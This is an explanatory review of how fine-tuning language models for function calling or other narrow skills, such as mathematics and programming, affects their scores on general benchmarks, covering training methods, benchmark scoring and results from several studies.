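# Capability trade-offs when a general language model is fine-tuned for function calling or another narrow skill

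## Function calling, fine-tuning and general benchmarks

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large and varied collection of writing, which enables it to answer factual questions, do arithmetic, write code and much else. They or their customers often then fine-tune it, which means training it again on a smaller set of data that serves one purpose. The model before fine-tuning is called the parent model. Fine-tuning usually improves the target skill, but it can also lower the model's scores on unrelated tests, and a lower score can be hard to interpret.

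Function calling is one such skill: the model answers a request by writing a structured call to a software function, with the function's name and arguments, which other software then runs. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company brought the skill to its commercial models in June 2023 by fine-tuning two snapshots (dated, fixed versions of a model), gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, to detect when a request needs a function and to write a call that fits that function. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift toward training models to use tools. Researchers at first used prompts alone to get unmodified models to use tools, turned to supervised training in 2023 and 2024, and have since relied increasingly on reinforcement learning. Even in the supervised period, a few projects aimed to teach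 tool use while protecting general ability.

### One function call from request to reply

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, has the weather in Paris as its running example. A user asks what the weather is like there. The application sends the model that question along with a description of each function on offer. In shortened form, the description is:

```
{"type": "function",
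 "name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Current weather in a city",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
                "required": ["location"]}}
```

This is JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a label. The last three lines tell the model that the function takes one argument, a piece of text named "location". The model replies with a call and no prose:

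```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}
```

The model runs nothing itself. The application reads the call, runs its own weather function and gets a result:

```
{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}
```

It then sends the model everything from the function description to this result, and the model writes the user a reply saying that the weather in Paris today is 25C.

The model reads function descriptions and writes function calls as text. OpenAI inserts the descriptions into the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model to use. Other developers train their models on other syntaxes, so anyone who tests several models needs a parser (a program that picks the call out of the model's output) to suit each one. The model also has to judge how many calls to write, which may be several or none.

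### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training data are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$. For function calling, $x$ holds the function descriptions and the request, and $y$ is the correct call. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. In other words, the model learns to give a high probability to each next piece of the example answer.

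In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training favours the good ones. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version for function calling. The model writes a group of candidate replies to the same request, and each candidate gets a reward of 1 if its call matches a reference call and 0 if it does not. The training software then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the candidate's "advantage". If two candidates out of eight match, the mean is 0.25, each match has an advantage of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6. Training then makes the matches more probable and the misses less probable. If all eight match or all eight miss, every reward equals the mean and the model learns almost nothing from that request.

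The supervised objective has no term that would preserve unrelated abilities, a point Abro and Tahir (2026) make about fine-tuning in general in *Spectral Unforgetting*. The RL objective of Zhang and colleagues penalizes the model for moving far from an earlier state, but the penalty applies only to the function-calling prompts in the training set, not to history questions or algebra.

Either kind of training can change every weight in the model, which is full-parameter training, or it can work through a cheaper method such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace the step in which a weight matrix $W_0$ turns an input vector $v$ into an output vector $h$ with

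$$h = W_0v + BAv$$

The original matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, stays frozen. Training changes only two small matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$). The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the original model. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the file stored for each new skill shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

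Abro and Tahir note that a model can still forget under LoRA, even though its original weights $W_0$ are frozen. This is because the model produces its answers with $W_0 + BA$, and $BA$ acts on every input, whether or not the input involves functions. LoRA also comes closer to full-parameter training as $r$ grows, so the rank matters when comparing experiments.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the "alignment tax"

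Training a neural network on something new can destroy what it learned before, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 in small connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's neural networks. They taught a network addition facts involving one, then facts involving two, and the network lost the first set as it learned the second. According to Abro and Tahir's summary of the 1989 account, a network spreads what it has learned over many shared weights, so an update that helps with a new task disturbs the weights that carry the old ones.

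A much-cited example of such a trade-off is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. They then had people rank the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the reward for RL on a further 31,000 prompts. People much preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, and they chose even those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But during the RL stage, scores fell below GPT-3's on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), the common-sense test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3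 was first trained on, and this did not make people like the model's answers any less.

InstructGPT was trained on a broad range of tasks, including story-writing, brainstorming and question answering, yet some of its scores still fell. A model trained only on function calls might fare worse, but that is a guess until someone tests it. In July 2023 OpenAI added a note to its announcement of the function-calling snapshots, saying that most metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. It advised customers who needed stability to stay on a fixed snapshot. The note does not settle the question, because it did not name the tasks or attribute any decline to function calling.

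### The general benchmarks

Researchers look for losses by running the parent and the fine-tuned model on general benchmarks, which test abilities outside the target skill. Seven of these benchmarks recur in this literature.

- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) gives its test set as 14,079 questions. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.
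- GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, training and test items together, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published. The model writes out a number, and guessing scores close to zero.
- HumanEval has 164 programming problems. A solution counts if it passes the problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Guessing scores zero.
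- TriviaQA has about 95,000 trivia questions with short free-text answers, and guessing again scores close to zero.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations, so guessing scores 25%. The usual test portion has 10,042 items. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that people get more than 95% right.
- WinoGrande gives a sentence with a blank and two names that might fill it, so guessing scores 50%. The answers to its test set are not public, and for that reason, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains, most papers report the 1,267 validation items.
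- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a demand for certain keywords or for an answer in JSON (*Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) gives the count and these examples). It has no fixed chance level.

The significance of a drop depends partly on the score expected from guessing. A fall from 60% to 42.5% on MMLU is a relative loss of under a third, but it removes half of the model's margin over the 25% chance level. The same fall on WinoGrande would put the model below the 50% chance level, which would suggest a fault in the test more than a loss of common sense. The number of problems in a benchmark also matters. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so a two-point drop there represents only three or four programs.

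### Two ways of marking multiple choice

A researcher can put the same MMLU question to the same model and mark the answer in two quite different ways.

Under likelihood marking, the evaluation harness (the software that runs the test) computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable option as the answer, so the model doesn't write anything. The options may be the letters A to D or the full text of each answer. When they are full text, longer options tend to have a lower total probability because they have more tokens, so researchers commonly report a normalised accuracy for HellaSwag, as *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) does.

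In generation-based scoring, the model writes a reply and the evaluation harness has to find the answer in it. *LangProBe* (2025) scores MMLU this way and counts a reply as correct only if the option found in it exactly matches the correct option's string.

The way a multiple-choice benchmark is scored can determine whether a model appears to have any relevant knowledge. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, a family of models from the AI company DeepMind. The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance on MMLU only when it was scored on the text of the answers rather than their letters. The paper also used an artificial test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given token. The 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on this test, but the 7-billion one did not. So the smaller model had some of the knowledge MMLU tests but could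 not connect it to a letter.

Fine-tuning can cause the same gap. A model that has learned to answer in JSON may rank the four options as well as the original model does but write a reply from which the harness cannot extract an answer letter. Its generation score would fall even though its likelihood score held steady.

### What BFCL measures

The usual test of function calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Each of its single-turn tasks consists of one request, and the tasks differ in how many functions are available and how many calls the request needs. The definitions of the four calling categories below follow *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026).

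| Category | Functions on offer | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one |
| Multiple | several | one |
| Parallel | one or more | several |
| Parallel-multiple | several | several |
| Irrelevance | none that fits | none |

BFCL mostly compares the structure of calls, because running every call against real software would be slow. A program parses the model's call into a tree that separates the function's name and each argument, then checks the tree against a reference. *Notation Matters* (2026) points out that, unlike a second language model used as a judge, this method always gives the same output the same mark.

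*RC-GRPO* (2026) counts 200 multi-turn tasks in the benchmark, typically three to ten turns long, in which the model works with a simulated file system, a mock social network, a support-ticket system or a set of mathematical tools. Some tasks leave out a function or an argument that the model needs. According to *BFCL v3*, a documentation page for the EvalScope harness, the marking program checks the state of the simulated system after each turn.

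BFCL's irrelevance tasks test whether a model refrains from calling a function when none of the available ones fits the request. In one task, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only function available computes body mass index, so the model should not call it. A model can be good at writing calls and still fail such tasks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports results for several models, with scores on simple calls mostly between 79% and 94%, while two of the irrelevance scores are 36.3% and 94.2%. The irrelevance tasks are also the part of BFCL that comes closest to measuring a side effect of fine-tuning, since a model trained only on requests that need a call has had no practice in declining.

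A BFCL score depends on which version of the benchmark was used and which categories were run. The benchmark's software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions: the first had the basic call types, the second added tasks contributed by companies and open-source users, the third added multi-turn tasks, and the fourth added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Many papers run only some of the categories. *Apertus 1.5* leaves out the multi-turn ones and warns that its numbers are not comparable with the public leaderboard. The software counts any category that was not run as zero, so its overall score is too low when only a subset is run.

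### What a lower score can mean

A regression is a real fall in what a model can or will do, compared with its parent or its previous version. A benchmark artefact is a change in score caused by how someone ran or marked the test. Checking whether the ability behind the score has changed helps to tell them apart.

Fine-tuning may erase an ability by changing the weights that carried it. In that case, rewording the question won't bring the ability back. This is catastrophic forgetting as described in 1989.

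Alternatively, the model may still have the ability but not show it. Abro and Tahir allow for this when they write that fine-tuning can "overwrite, distort, or suppress" earlier behaviour. A model that answers an arithmetic question by calling a calculator that does not exist may still be able to do the sum, and a plainer prompt might be enough to get the answer. Whether this counts as a regression depends on where it happens, and some cases will be borderline. Users lose something if it happens in ordinary use, even if the weights still contain the ability, but a drop that appears only under one benchmark's unusual prompt is closer to an artefact.

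A good answer may also get no credit. IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), reports both a strict and a loose score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) illustrates the difference with a reply that opens with a phrase like "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correct JSON, which passes the loose check but fails the strict one. A fine-tuned model that has merely become chattier than its parent would therefore score lower under strict marking. Strict marking can still be fair, since a program that expects pure JSON would fail on the same reply.

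Very small drops may be noise. Abro and Tahir found that scores in their set-up drifted by about one percentage point in either direction, and they count a drop as damage only if it is at least three points.

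## Experiments that train a model on function calls and test it on everything else

In five studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers scored models on general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning them on function calls. The damage ranged from none to nearly ruining the model. All five studies used supervised fine-tuning on models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so they offer little evidence about reinforcement learning or large commercial models.

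### Three studies from 2024

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *CITI*, trained three chat models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct) on two collections of tool-use examples, API-Bank and ToolAlpaca. They trained each model once with full-parameter training and once with LoRA at rank 16. Each run made two passes through the data, which contained only tool examples. They tested general ability with GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a stronger language model grades replies in two-turn conversations out of ten, and Hao and colleagues converted these grades to a scale of 100.

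Training on API-Bank raised Llama-3's share of correct calls from 33.3% to 56.5% with full-parameter training and to 66.0% with LoRA. Full-parameter training also cut the GSM8K score from 79.5% to 26.4%, TriviaQA from 64.8% to 50.1% and MT-Bench from 80.1 to 33.9. After LoRA, these scores were 76.9%, 64.8% and 68.0. LoRA therefore improved function calling more and did less damage to other skills. The pattern was the same with ToolAlpaca.

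Mistral fared worst. After full-parameter training on API-Bank, it solved 2.1% of GSM8K, down from 44.8%, and scored 10.6 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 10. Its share of correct function calls also fell, from 53.7% to 47.9%. It is hard to call this a trade-off, since the training damaged the model's abilities generally, including the one it was meant to improve. A lower learning rate might have avoided the damage.

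The HumanEval scores need more caution. Llama-3 and Mistral both fell to exactly zero after full-parameter training on API-Bank. Phi-3 fell to zero after LoRA but kept 51.8% after full-parameter training, which should have been harsher. In an appendix, Hao and colleagues explain that the test software finds the program in a reply by matching a text pattern, and that fine-tuned models may write code in a form the pattern misses. They left the pattern unchanged so that all models would face the same test. Phi-3's zero is probably a benchmark artefact, because the same LoRA-trained model still solved 75.8% of GSM8K, and it's implausible that a model able to do that could not write any of 164 short programs.

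MT-Bench is the better evidence here because it doesn't depend on finding code in a reply. All six LoRA runs lost between 6 and 13 points on it, including Mistral's run on API-Bank, whose other three general scores rose slightly. LoRA seems to have left these models' knowledge and arithmetic mostly intact while making them worse at conversation.

In *Alopex*, Ran, Xu and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned four models intended for phones, each with roughly 2 billion parameters, on requests for ten Android functions, such as taking a photo. A program combined stock phrases ("Can I", "take a selfie", "with the front-facing camera") into 1,000 requests for each function, 200 of them for training. Nearly every trained model called the right function with the right arguments about 99% of the time.

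Ran and colleagues open their paper by reporting a 16% fall on MMLU that left models guessing at random. Their results show the same gap, in percentage points, between Gemma 2B (41.7%) and Octopus-v2 (25.7%). Octopus-v2 is an earlier function-calling model that another team built on Gemma 2B, so the 16% figure probably describes that team's model. The models that Ran and colleagues trained themselves fell by 1 to 13 points.

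The four models differed this much even though they all learned from the same data. Gemma 2B dropped to 28.9% on MMLU, not far above the 25% that guessing would give, fell from 18.1% to 3.3% on GSM8K, and lost eight points on HellaSwag. Fox-1, a model from the company where most of the team worked, lost only one point on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The evaluation harness that Ran and colleagues used normally scores MMLU and HellaSwag by the likelihood a model assigns to each answer choice, so Gemma's losses there probably reflect lost ability, while part of its drop on GSM8K could be due to the format of its answers.

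The layout of the training examples mattered too. In the first layout, the model saw only the request and learned to write the call followed by a description of the function. In the second, it saw all ten descriptions before the request and learned to write only the call. Qwen1.5-1.8B's GSM8K score fell from 33.7% to 3.5% with the first layout but only to 27.9% with the second. The layout made little difference to Gemma. Ran and colleagues did ten experiments for each model and reported the best result, so the spread between runs is unknown and some of these differences may be due to chance. Mixing textbook passages into the training data recovered part of the loss in most of the models.

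In *TOOLFLOW*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found no loss of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4, with tools from a pool of more than 16,000. Their software first picked tools that plausibly belong together, such as a flight-booking tool and a weather tool, which both need a location. GPT-4 then planned the whole conversation and played the user, the assistant and the tools. The plans included small talk and other turns that needed no tool, and the assistant asked the user for missing details before making a call.

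Training raised the model's BFCL score from 78.1% to 82.6%. Its scores also rose from 69.3% to 69.8% on MMLU, from 63.2% to 63.3% on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), and from 7.34 to 7.62 out of ten on MT-Bench.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same parent on three cruder versions of the data, each with 8,000 conversations. The MT-Bench score fell to 6.91 without the plan, and was 7.31 with randomly chosen tools and 7.01 with neither refinement. MMLU stayed within half a point of the parent in all three cases. The cruder data therefore seems to have hurt conversation but not knowledge, much as LoRA did in the CITI experiments. However, MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, and its usual judge is GPT-4, so the model may have gained some points by learning to write like GPT-4.

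A further experiment gives the idea some support. Wang and colleagues drew ten training sets of 4,000 conversations from the pooled data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the parent model on each. Models scored higher on MT-Bench when consecutive turns in their training conversations were closer in meaning, with a correlation of 0.65. This is one of 32 correlations computed on only ten models, so it still needs to be confirmed.

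### Two later studies

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for forgetting while developing a training method called FunReason. The parent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, specialises in programming. They trained it on 60,000 function-calling examples, each with a passage of reasoning before the call. The reasoning averages 351 tokens and the call 31, so ordinary SFT mostly trains the model to imitate the reasoning. FunReason changes the balance between the two parts and adds a round of training on the model's own corrected output.

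Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the BFCL score from 76.9% to 81.9% but cut the HumanEval score from 86.6% to 47.0%, or 65 fewer problems solved out of 164. FunReason scored 83.7% on BFCL and 84.1% on HumanEval.

A loss of 65 programs is far too large to be noise, but it isn't clear that the model lost its ability to program. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, ordinary SFT lowered the score only from 81.2% to 69.0%. If the model had forgotten how to write Python, the HumanEval and MBPP scores should have fallen by more similar amounts. HumanEval gives the model the first lines of a function to complete, while MBPP describes a task in words. The training may have interfered more with completing functions, but it is impossible to tell without the failed replies.

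This study also illustrates a gap in the evidence on RL. Its BFCL table includes models that other teams trained for tool use with RL, and one of them, Tool-N1-7B, scores 82.0%. But the code tests cover only the parent, the SFT model and the FunReason model, so the study doesn't show how much coding ability the RL models lost, if any.

Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained models to memorize 23 tools for managing industrial equipment so that the prompt could omit the tool descriptions and shrink from about 2,400 tokens to 128. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen original weights at reduced precision, here 8 bits. Each model trained at rank 32 for two passes over about 1,740 examples.

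The fine-tuning worked as intended. The main measure compares the tools in a model's plan with those in a reference plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original Gemma scored 0.47 with the tool descriptions in the prompt and 0 without them. Without the descriptions, the fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.635 and the fine-tuned Qwen3 scored 0.605.

Shemla and colleagues tested general ability with 100 multiple-choice questions: 40 from MMLU, 30 from HellaSwag and 30 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Gemma's score fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen3's from 75% to 46%. Guessing would score about 25%, so Qwen3's margin over chance fell from 50 points to 21. They describe Qwen3 as retaining 61% of its performance, which is the ratio of its raw scores and doesn't account for guessing.

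A hundred questions is a small test, but the Gemma result is stronger than it looks, because Shemla and colleagues compared the two models question by question. The fine-tuned model got 21 questions wrong that its parent had got right, and 4 right that its parent had got wrong. If training had made no difference, each of these 25 changes would have been as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 would then be

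$$2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{25}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{25}\approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. They also ruled out the reduced precision as the cause. The untrained Gemma scored 84% at normal precision and 87% at 8 bits, so storing the weights in 8 bits did not lower its score.

Other conclusions from the same experiment are weaker. Shemla and colleagues infer a trade-off because a smaller LoRA adapter, of rank 8, scored 69% on the general questions while one of rank 32 scored 67%, a difference of two questions. The smaller adapter also wrote slightly worse plans, graded 3.77 out of 5 against 3.88, but other runs of the rank-32 configuration got 3.60 and 3.78. The results by subject also depend on very few questions. Qwen3's drop from 75% to 25% on logical fallacies means it gave two correct answers instead of six.

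It is also unclear whether the models forgot the answers or stopped giving them. The test let a model reason for up to 512 tokens, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the final answer. This grading is more forgiving than matching a fixed text pattern, but a model that had learned to respond to everything with a plan for industrial tools would still fail geography questions, even if it knew the answers.

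The table gives the main before-and-after figures. MT-Bench scores are out of 100, and all other figures except the plan scores are percentages. The rows for Ran and colleagues use the layout with descriptions in the prompt, and the FunReason row shows ordinary SFT.

| Study | Parent model | Training | Tool test | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, CITI | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | API-Bank, full-parameter | 33.3 → 56.5 | GSM8K 79.5 → 26.4; HumanEval 59.2 → 0; TriviaQA 64.8 → 50.1; MT-Bench 80.1 → 33.9 |
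| | | API-Bank, LoRA | 33.3 → 66.0 | GSM8K 79.5 → 76.9; HumanEval 59.2 → 53.1; TriviaQA 64.8 → 64.8; MT-Bench 80.1 → 68.0 |
| | | ToolAlpaca, full-parameter | 12.3 → 55.3 | GSM8K 79.5 → 30.3; HumanEval 59.2 → 0.6; TriviaQA 64.8 → 56.0; MT-Bench 80.1 → 50.8 |
| | | ToolAlpaca, LoRA | 12.3 → 71.1 | GSM8K 79.5 → 73.5; HumanEval 59.2 → 31.7; TriviaQA 64.8 → 65.2; MT-Bench 80.1 → 73.8 |
| Ran and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Ten phone functions, full-parameter | 48.9 → 99.7 | MMLU 41.7 → 28.9; GSM8K 18.1 → 3.3; HellaSwag 71.5 → 63.2 |
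| | Fox-1 1.6B | Ten phone functions, full-parameter | 10.2 → 99.7 | MMLU 43.0 → 41.9; GSM8K 36.5 → 32.5; HellaSwag 62.7 → 61.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8,000 varied conversations, SFT | 78.1 → 82.6 | MMLU 69.3 → 69.8; BBH 63.2 → 63.3; MT-Bench 73.4 → 76.2 |
| Hao and colleagues, FunReason | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 60,000 calls with reasoning, SFT | 76.9 → 81.9 | HumanEval 86.6 → 47.0; MBPP 81.2 → 69.0 |
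| Shemla and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 23 industrial tools, QLoRA | plan score 0.47 → 0.635 | 100 mixed questions 84 → 67 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 23 industrial tools, QLoRA | plan score 0.605 after training | 100 mixed questions 75 → 46 |

### Why the losses differ

The studies differ in almost every respect, so the most useful comparisons are within a single study, where fewer things change at once.

The strength of the training affects how much a model loses. In the CITI experiments, which used the same parent model and data for both methods, full-parameter training lowered Llama-3's GSM8K score by 53 points and LoRA lowered it by three. The learning rates also differed, so the gap may not be due only to the choice of method. Ran and colleagues, who saw large losses in three of their four models, tried learning rates up to 25 times the one that Hao and colleagues used for full-parameter training.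 LoRA can also cause large losses. Shemla and colleagues used it to train a number of parameters equal to less than 2% of each model's total, and one model lost 29 points.

Between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters, smaller models did not consistently lose more than larger ones, even though they have less room for a new skill. Fox-1, among the smallest models in the table, lost little, while Llama-3-8B, among the largest, lost a great deal. Ran and colleagues' four models are close in size and learned from identical data, so something else about a parent model, perhaps how its developers first trained it, must affect how easily it forgets.

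The variety of the data is a more promising explanation. ToolFlow, the one study without a loss, used conversations about thousands of tools, while Ran and colleagues trained their models on ten functions and a few dozen stock phrases. Still, a large number of tools isn't enough on its own. The FunReason data cover 3,673 functions, and ordinary SFT on them lowered HumanEval by 40 points. Unlike the FunReason data, the ToolFlow conversations included turns in which the assistant simply talked, and a model trained on a version with fewer of those turns scored lower on MT-Bench.

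Having to memorise tools may also contribute to the loss of general ability, though none of the studies isolates this factor. If the prompt includes the tool descriptions, the model only has to learn to read them and write a call; otherwise it must store the tools in its weights. Both of Shemla and colleagues' models had to memorise their tools, and both had large losses. In the Alopex experiments, two of the four models lost much more when the training layout left out the descriptions. The other two showed little difference between layouts, and Llama-3 had large losses under full-parameter training with either one, so memorising can explain at most part of the loss.

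Whether a model appears to keep its other abilities also depends on which tests are run. Scores changed least on TriviaQA in the CITI experiments and fell most on GSM8K in the Alopex ones. Wang and colleagues ran neither GSM8K nor a programming test. Their result is good evidence that careful training can preserve knowledge and conversation, but it doesn't show whether their model would have kept its scores on the tests where other models got worse. FunReason did the reverse and tested a programming model only on programming, where its scores had the most room to fall.

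### Losses close to the target skill

Fine-tuning can also harm abilities that tool use requires, such as judging whether to call a function at all. A model needs this judgement when, for example, a user writes only "How are you?"

None of the five studies reports a separate score for requests that need no call, although BFCL's irrelevance tasks measure this. Wang and colleagues included many turns without a call in their training data but used only the BFCL categories in which a call is the right answer. In a side experiment, Hao and colleagues trained six versions of Llama-3, changing only a fifth of the network's components in each. Four of the six never omitted a call in 399 test items that required one, but a model that called a function in reply to every request would achieve the same result.

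Some turns in API-Bank require a reply in words, which the benchmark scores by its overlap with a reference reply. After full-parameter training, Mistral's score on this measure fell from 32.4 to 2.2, although it still got 47.9% of its calls right. The model may have written function calls where it should have replied in words, or its prose may have been garbled. Its MT-Bench score suggests that its prose was poor.

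Trade-offs appear even within BFCL, which has an older set of synthetic tasks and a "live" set from real users. In the FunReason study, Hao and colleagues found that ordinary SFT raised Llama-3.2-3B from 55.8% to 70.0% on the live tasks but lowered it from 80.6% to 75.9% on the synthetic ones. A model's overall score can therefore rise while it gets worse at one kind of call. Another team's RL-trained version of the same model scored 56.9% on the live tasks and 74.4% on the synthetic ones, which put it below the original model overall.

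A gain on BFCL may also fail to carry over to other tests of tool use. *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reran several tool benchmarks on 41 models, including some function-calling models and their parents. One pair is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ToolACE-8B, which was fine-tuned from it for function calling. Two papers disagree about ToolACE-8B's scores on general benchmarks. On BFCL, the fine-tuning looks like a clear success, since the FunReason study reports 82.6% for ToolACE-8B and 72.7% for its parent.

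The results were more mixed on RoTBench, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reran. It separately scores choosing the tool, naming the right parameters and filling in their values. On its standard tasks, ToolACE-8B chose the right tool 41.0% of the time and its parent 64.8%, but ToolACE-8B filled in the correct values in 27.6% of tasks and its parent in only 17.1%. If a task counts at the last step only when the earlier steps succeeded, as the scores suggest, then ToolACE-8B completed two thirds of the tasks for which it had chosen the right tool, and its parent about a quarter. The fine-tuned model was worse at choosing tools but much better at handling their parameters. On SealTools, another benchmark, it was better at both.

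Older models show a sharper contrast. ToolLLaMA-2-7B was trained on about 16,000 real functions. On RoTBench, which uses the same format as that training data, it chose the right tool in 68.6% of the standard tasks, compared with 29.5% for the plain Llama-2-7B. On SealTools, which requires a different format, it scored 3.4 out of 100 for tool choice, compared with 59.3 for Llama-2. Only about 16% of its outputs had the required structure, because it had learned its training format so thoroughly that it could hardly write calls in any other.

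How much this counts as a loss depends on the use, since users would notice it only if they stopped using the training format, for example by moving the model to different software. Chen and colleagues also warn that some benchmarks have parsing rules written for particular models, and that at least 10% of the failures they examined came from errors in the benchmarks. Part of ToolACE-8B's apparent weakness at choosing tools may therefore come from how RoTBench parses its answers.

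Transfer isn't always poor. ToolACE-2, a later model in the same series that also started from Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right tool in 75.2% of RoTBench's standard tasks and got the values right in 44.8%, both well above Llama-3.1-8B's scores. The ToolFlow model also improved on all three tool benchmarks it was tested on, by 4 points on BFCL, 8 on API-Bank and 10 on ToolAlpaca.

### What these designs leave open

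Most of the results come from a single training run, as Shemla and colleagues acknowledge. Their repeated runs show how much results can vary with the same configuration. The largest losses, such as Llama-3's on GSM8K, are well beyond any plausible variation of this kind, but differences of two or three points could fall within it.

The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. The CITI, Alopex and FunReason papers each propose a way to prevent forgetting and use ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline, so a badly tuned baseline makes the new method look better. Hao and colleagues, for instance, report that on API-Bank their method preserves general performance 7.59% better than LoRA. This figure is an average difference in points over three models and four tests, and 5.1 of the 7.6 points come from a single comparison in which Phi-3 scores zero on HumanEval, a score their own appendix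 gives reason to doubt. Without that comparison, the average advantage would be 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because finding no loss makes their training data look better.

None of the five studies compares its general scores with those of the same parent model fine-tuned on a similar amount of unrelated material with the same settings. Without this control, a loss can't be attributed to function calling itself. Hao and colleagues did train a version of Llama-3 on code, but used it only to study changes inside the network. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning on function calls can seriously damage a model's general performance, but not that function calls are more harmful than other narrow training data.

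## Experiments with mathematics, code and other narrow skills

Models fine-tuned on mathematics, programming, nutrition, law or compass directions also score lower on tests outside their target skill, sometimes by as much as the function-calling models did. It is harder to say how much ability they lose, because many of the largest drops are on tests that score an answer's format rather than its content.

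### Nineteen models and their parents

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning with the models they were tuned from. Sixteen were popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Eight of these were trained on mathematics and eight on programming. All sixteen derive from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most learned from long worked solutions. Tang and colleagues trained the other three themselves to estimate nutrients, using 40,000 English descriptions of meals.

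The table gives the averages for each group. Figures are percentages, except for the two rows on nutrition error, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Test | What the score measures | Parent | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (target skill) | correct answer | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| | MathIF | correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| | MathIF | all formatting demands met | 50.1 | 21.3 |
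| | IFEval | all instructions met, strict marking | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| | MGSM | word for "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench (target skill) | working program | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| | LiveCodeBenchIF | working program | 17.3 | 53.8 |
| | LiveCodeBenchIF | exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| | IFEval | all instructions met, strict marking | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| | SQuAD2.0 (reading, English) | correct answer | 86.1 | 62.5 |
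| | FQuAD2.0 (reading, French) | correct answer | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | correct answer | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | correct yes or no | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | English meals (target skill) | average error | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| | Non-English meals | average error | 85.6 | 59.6 |
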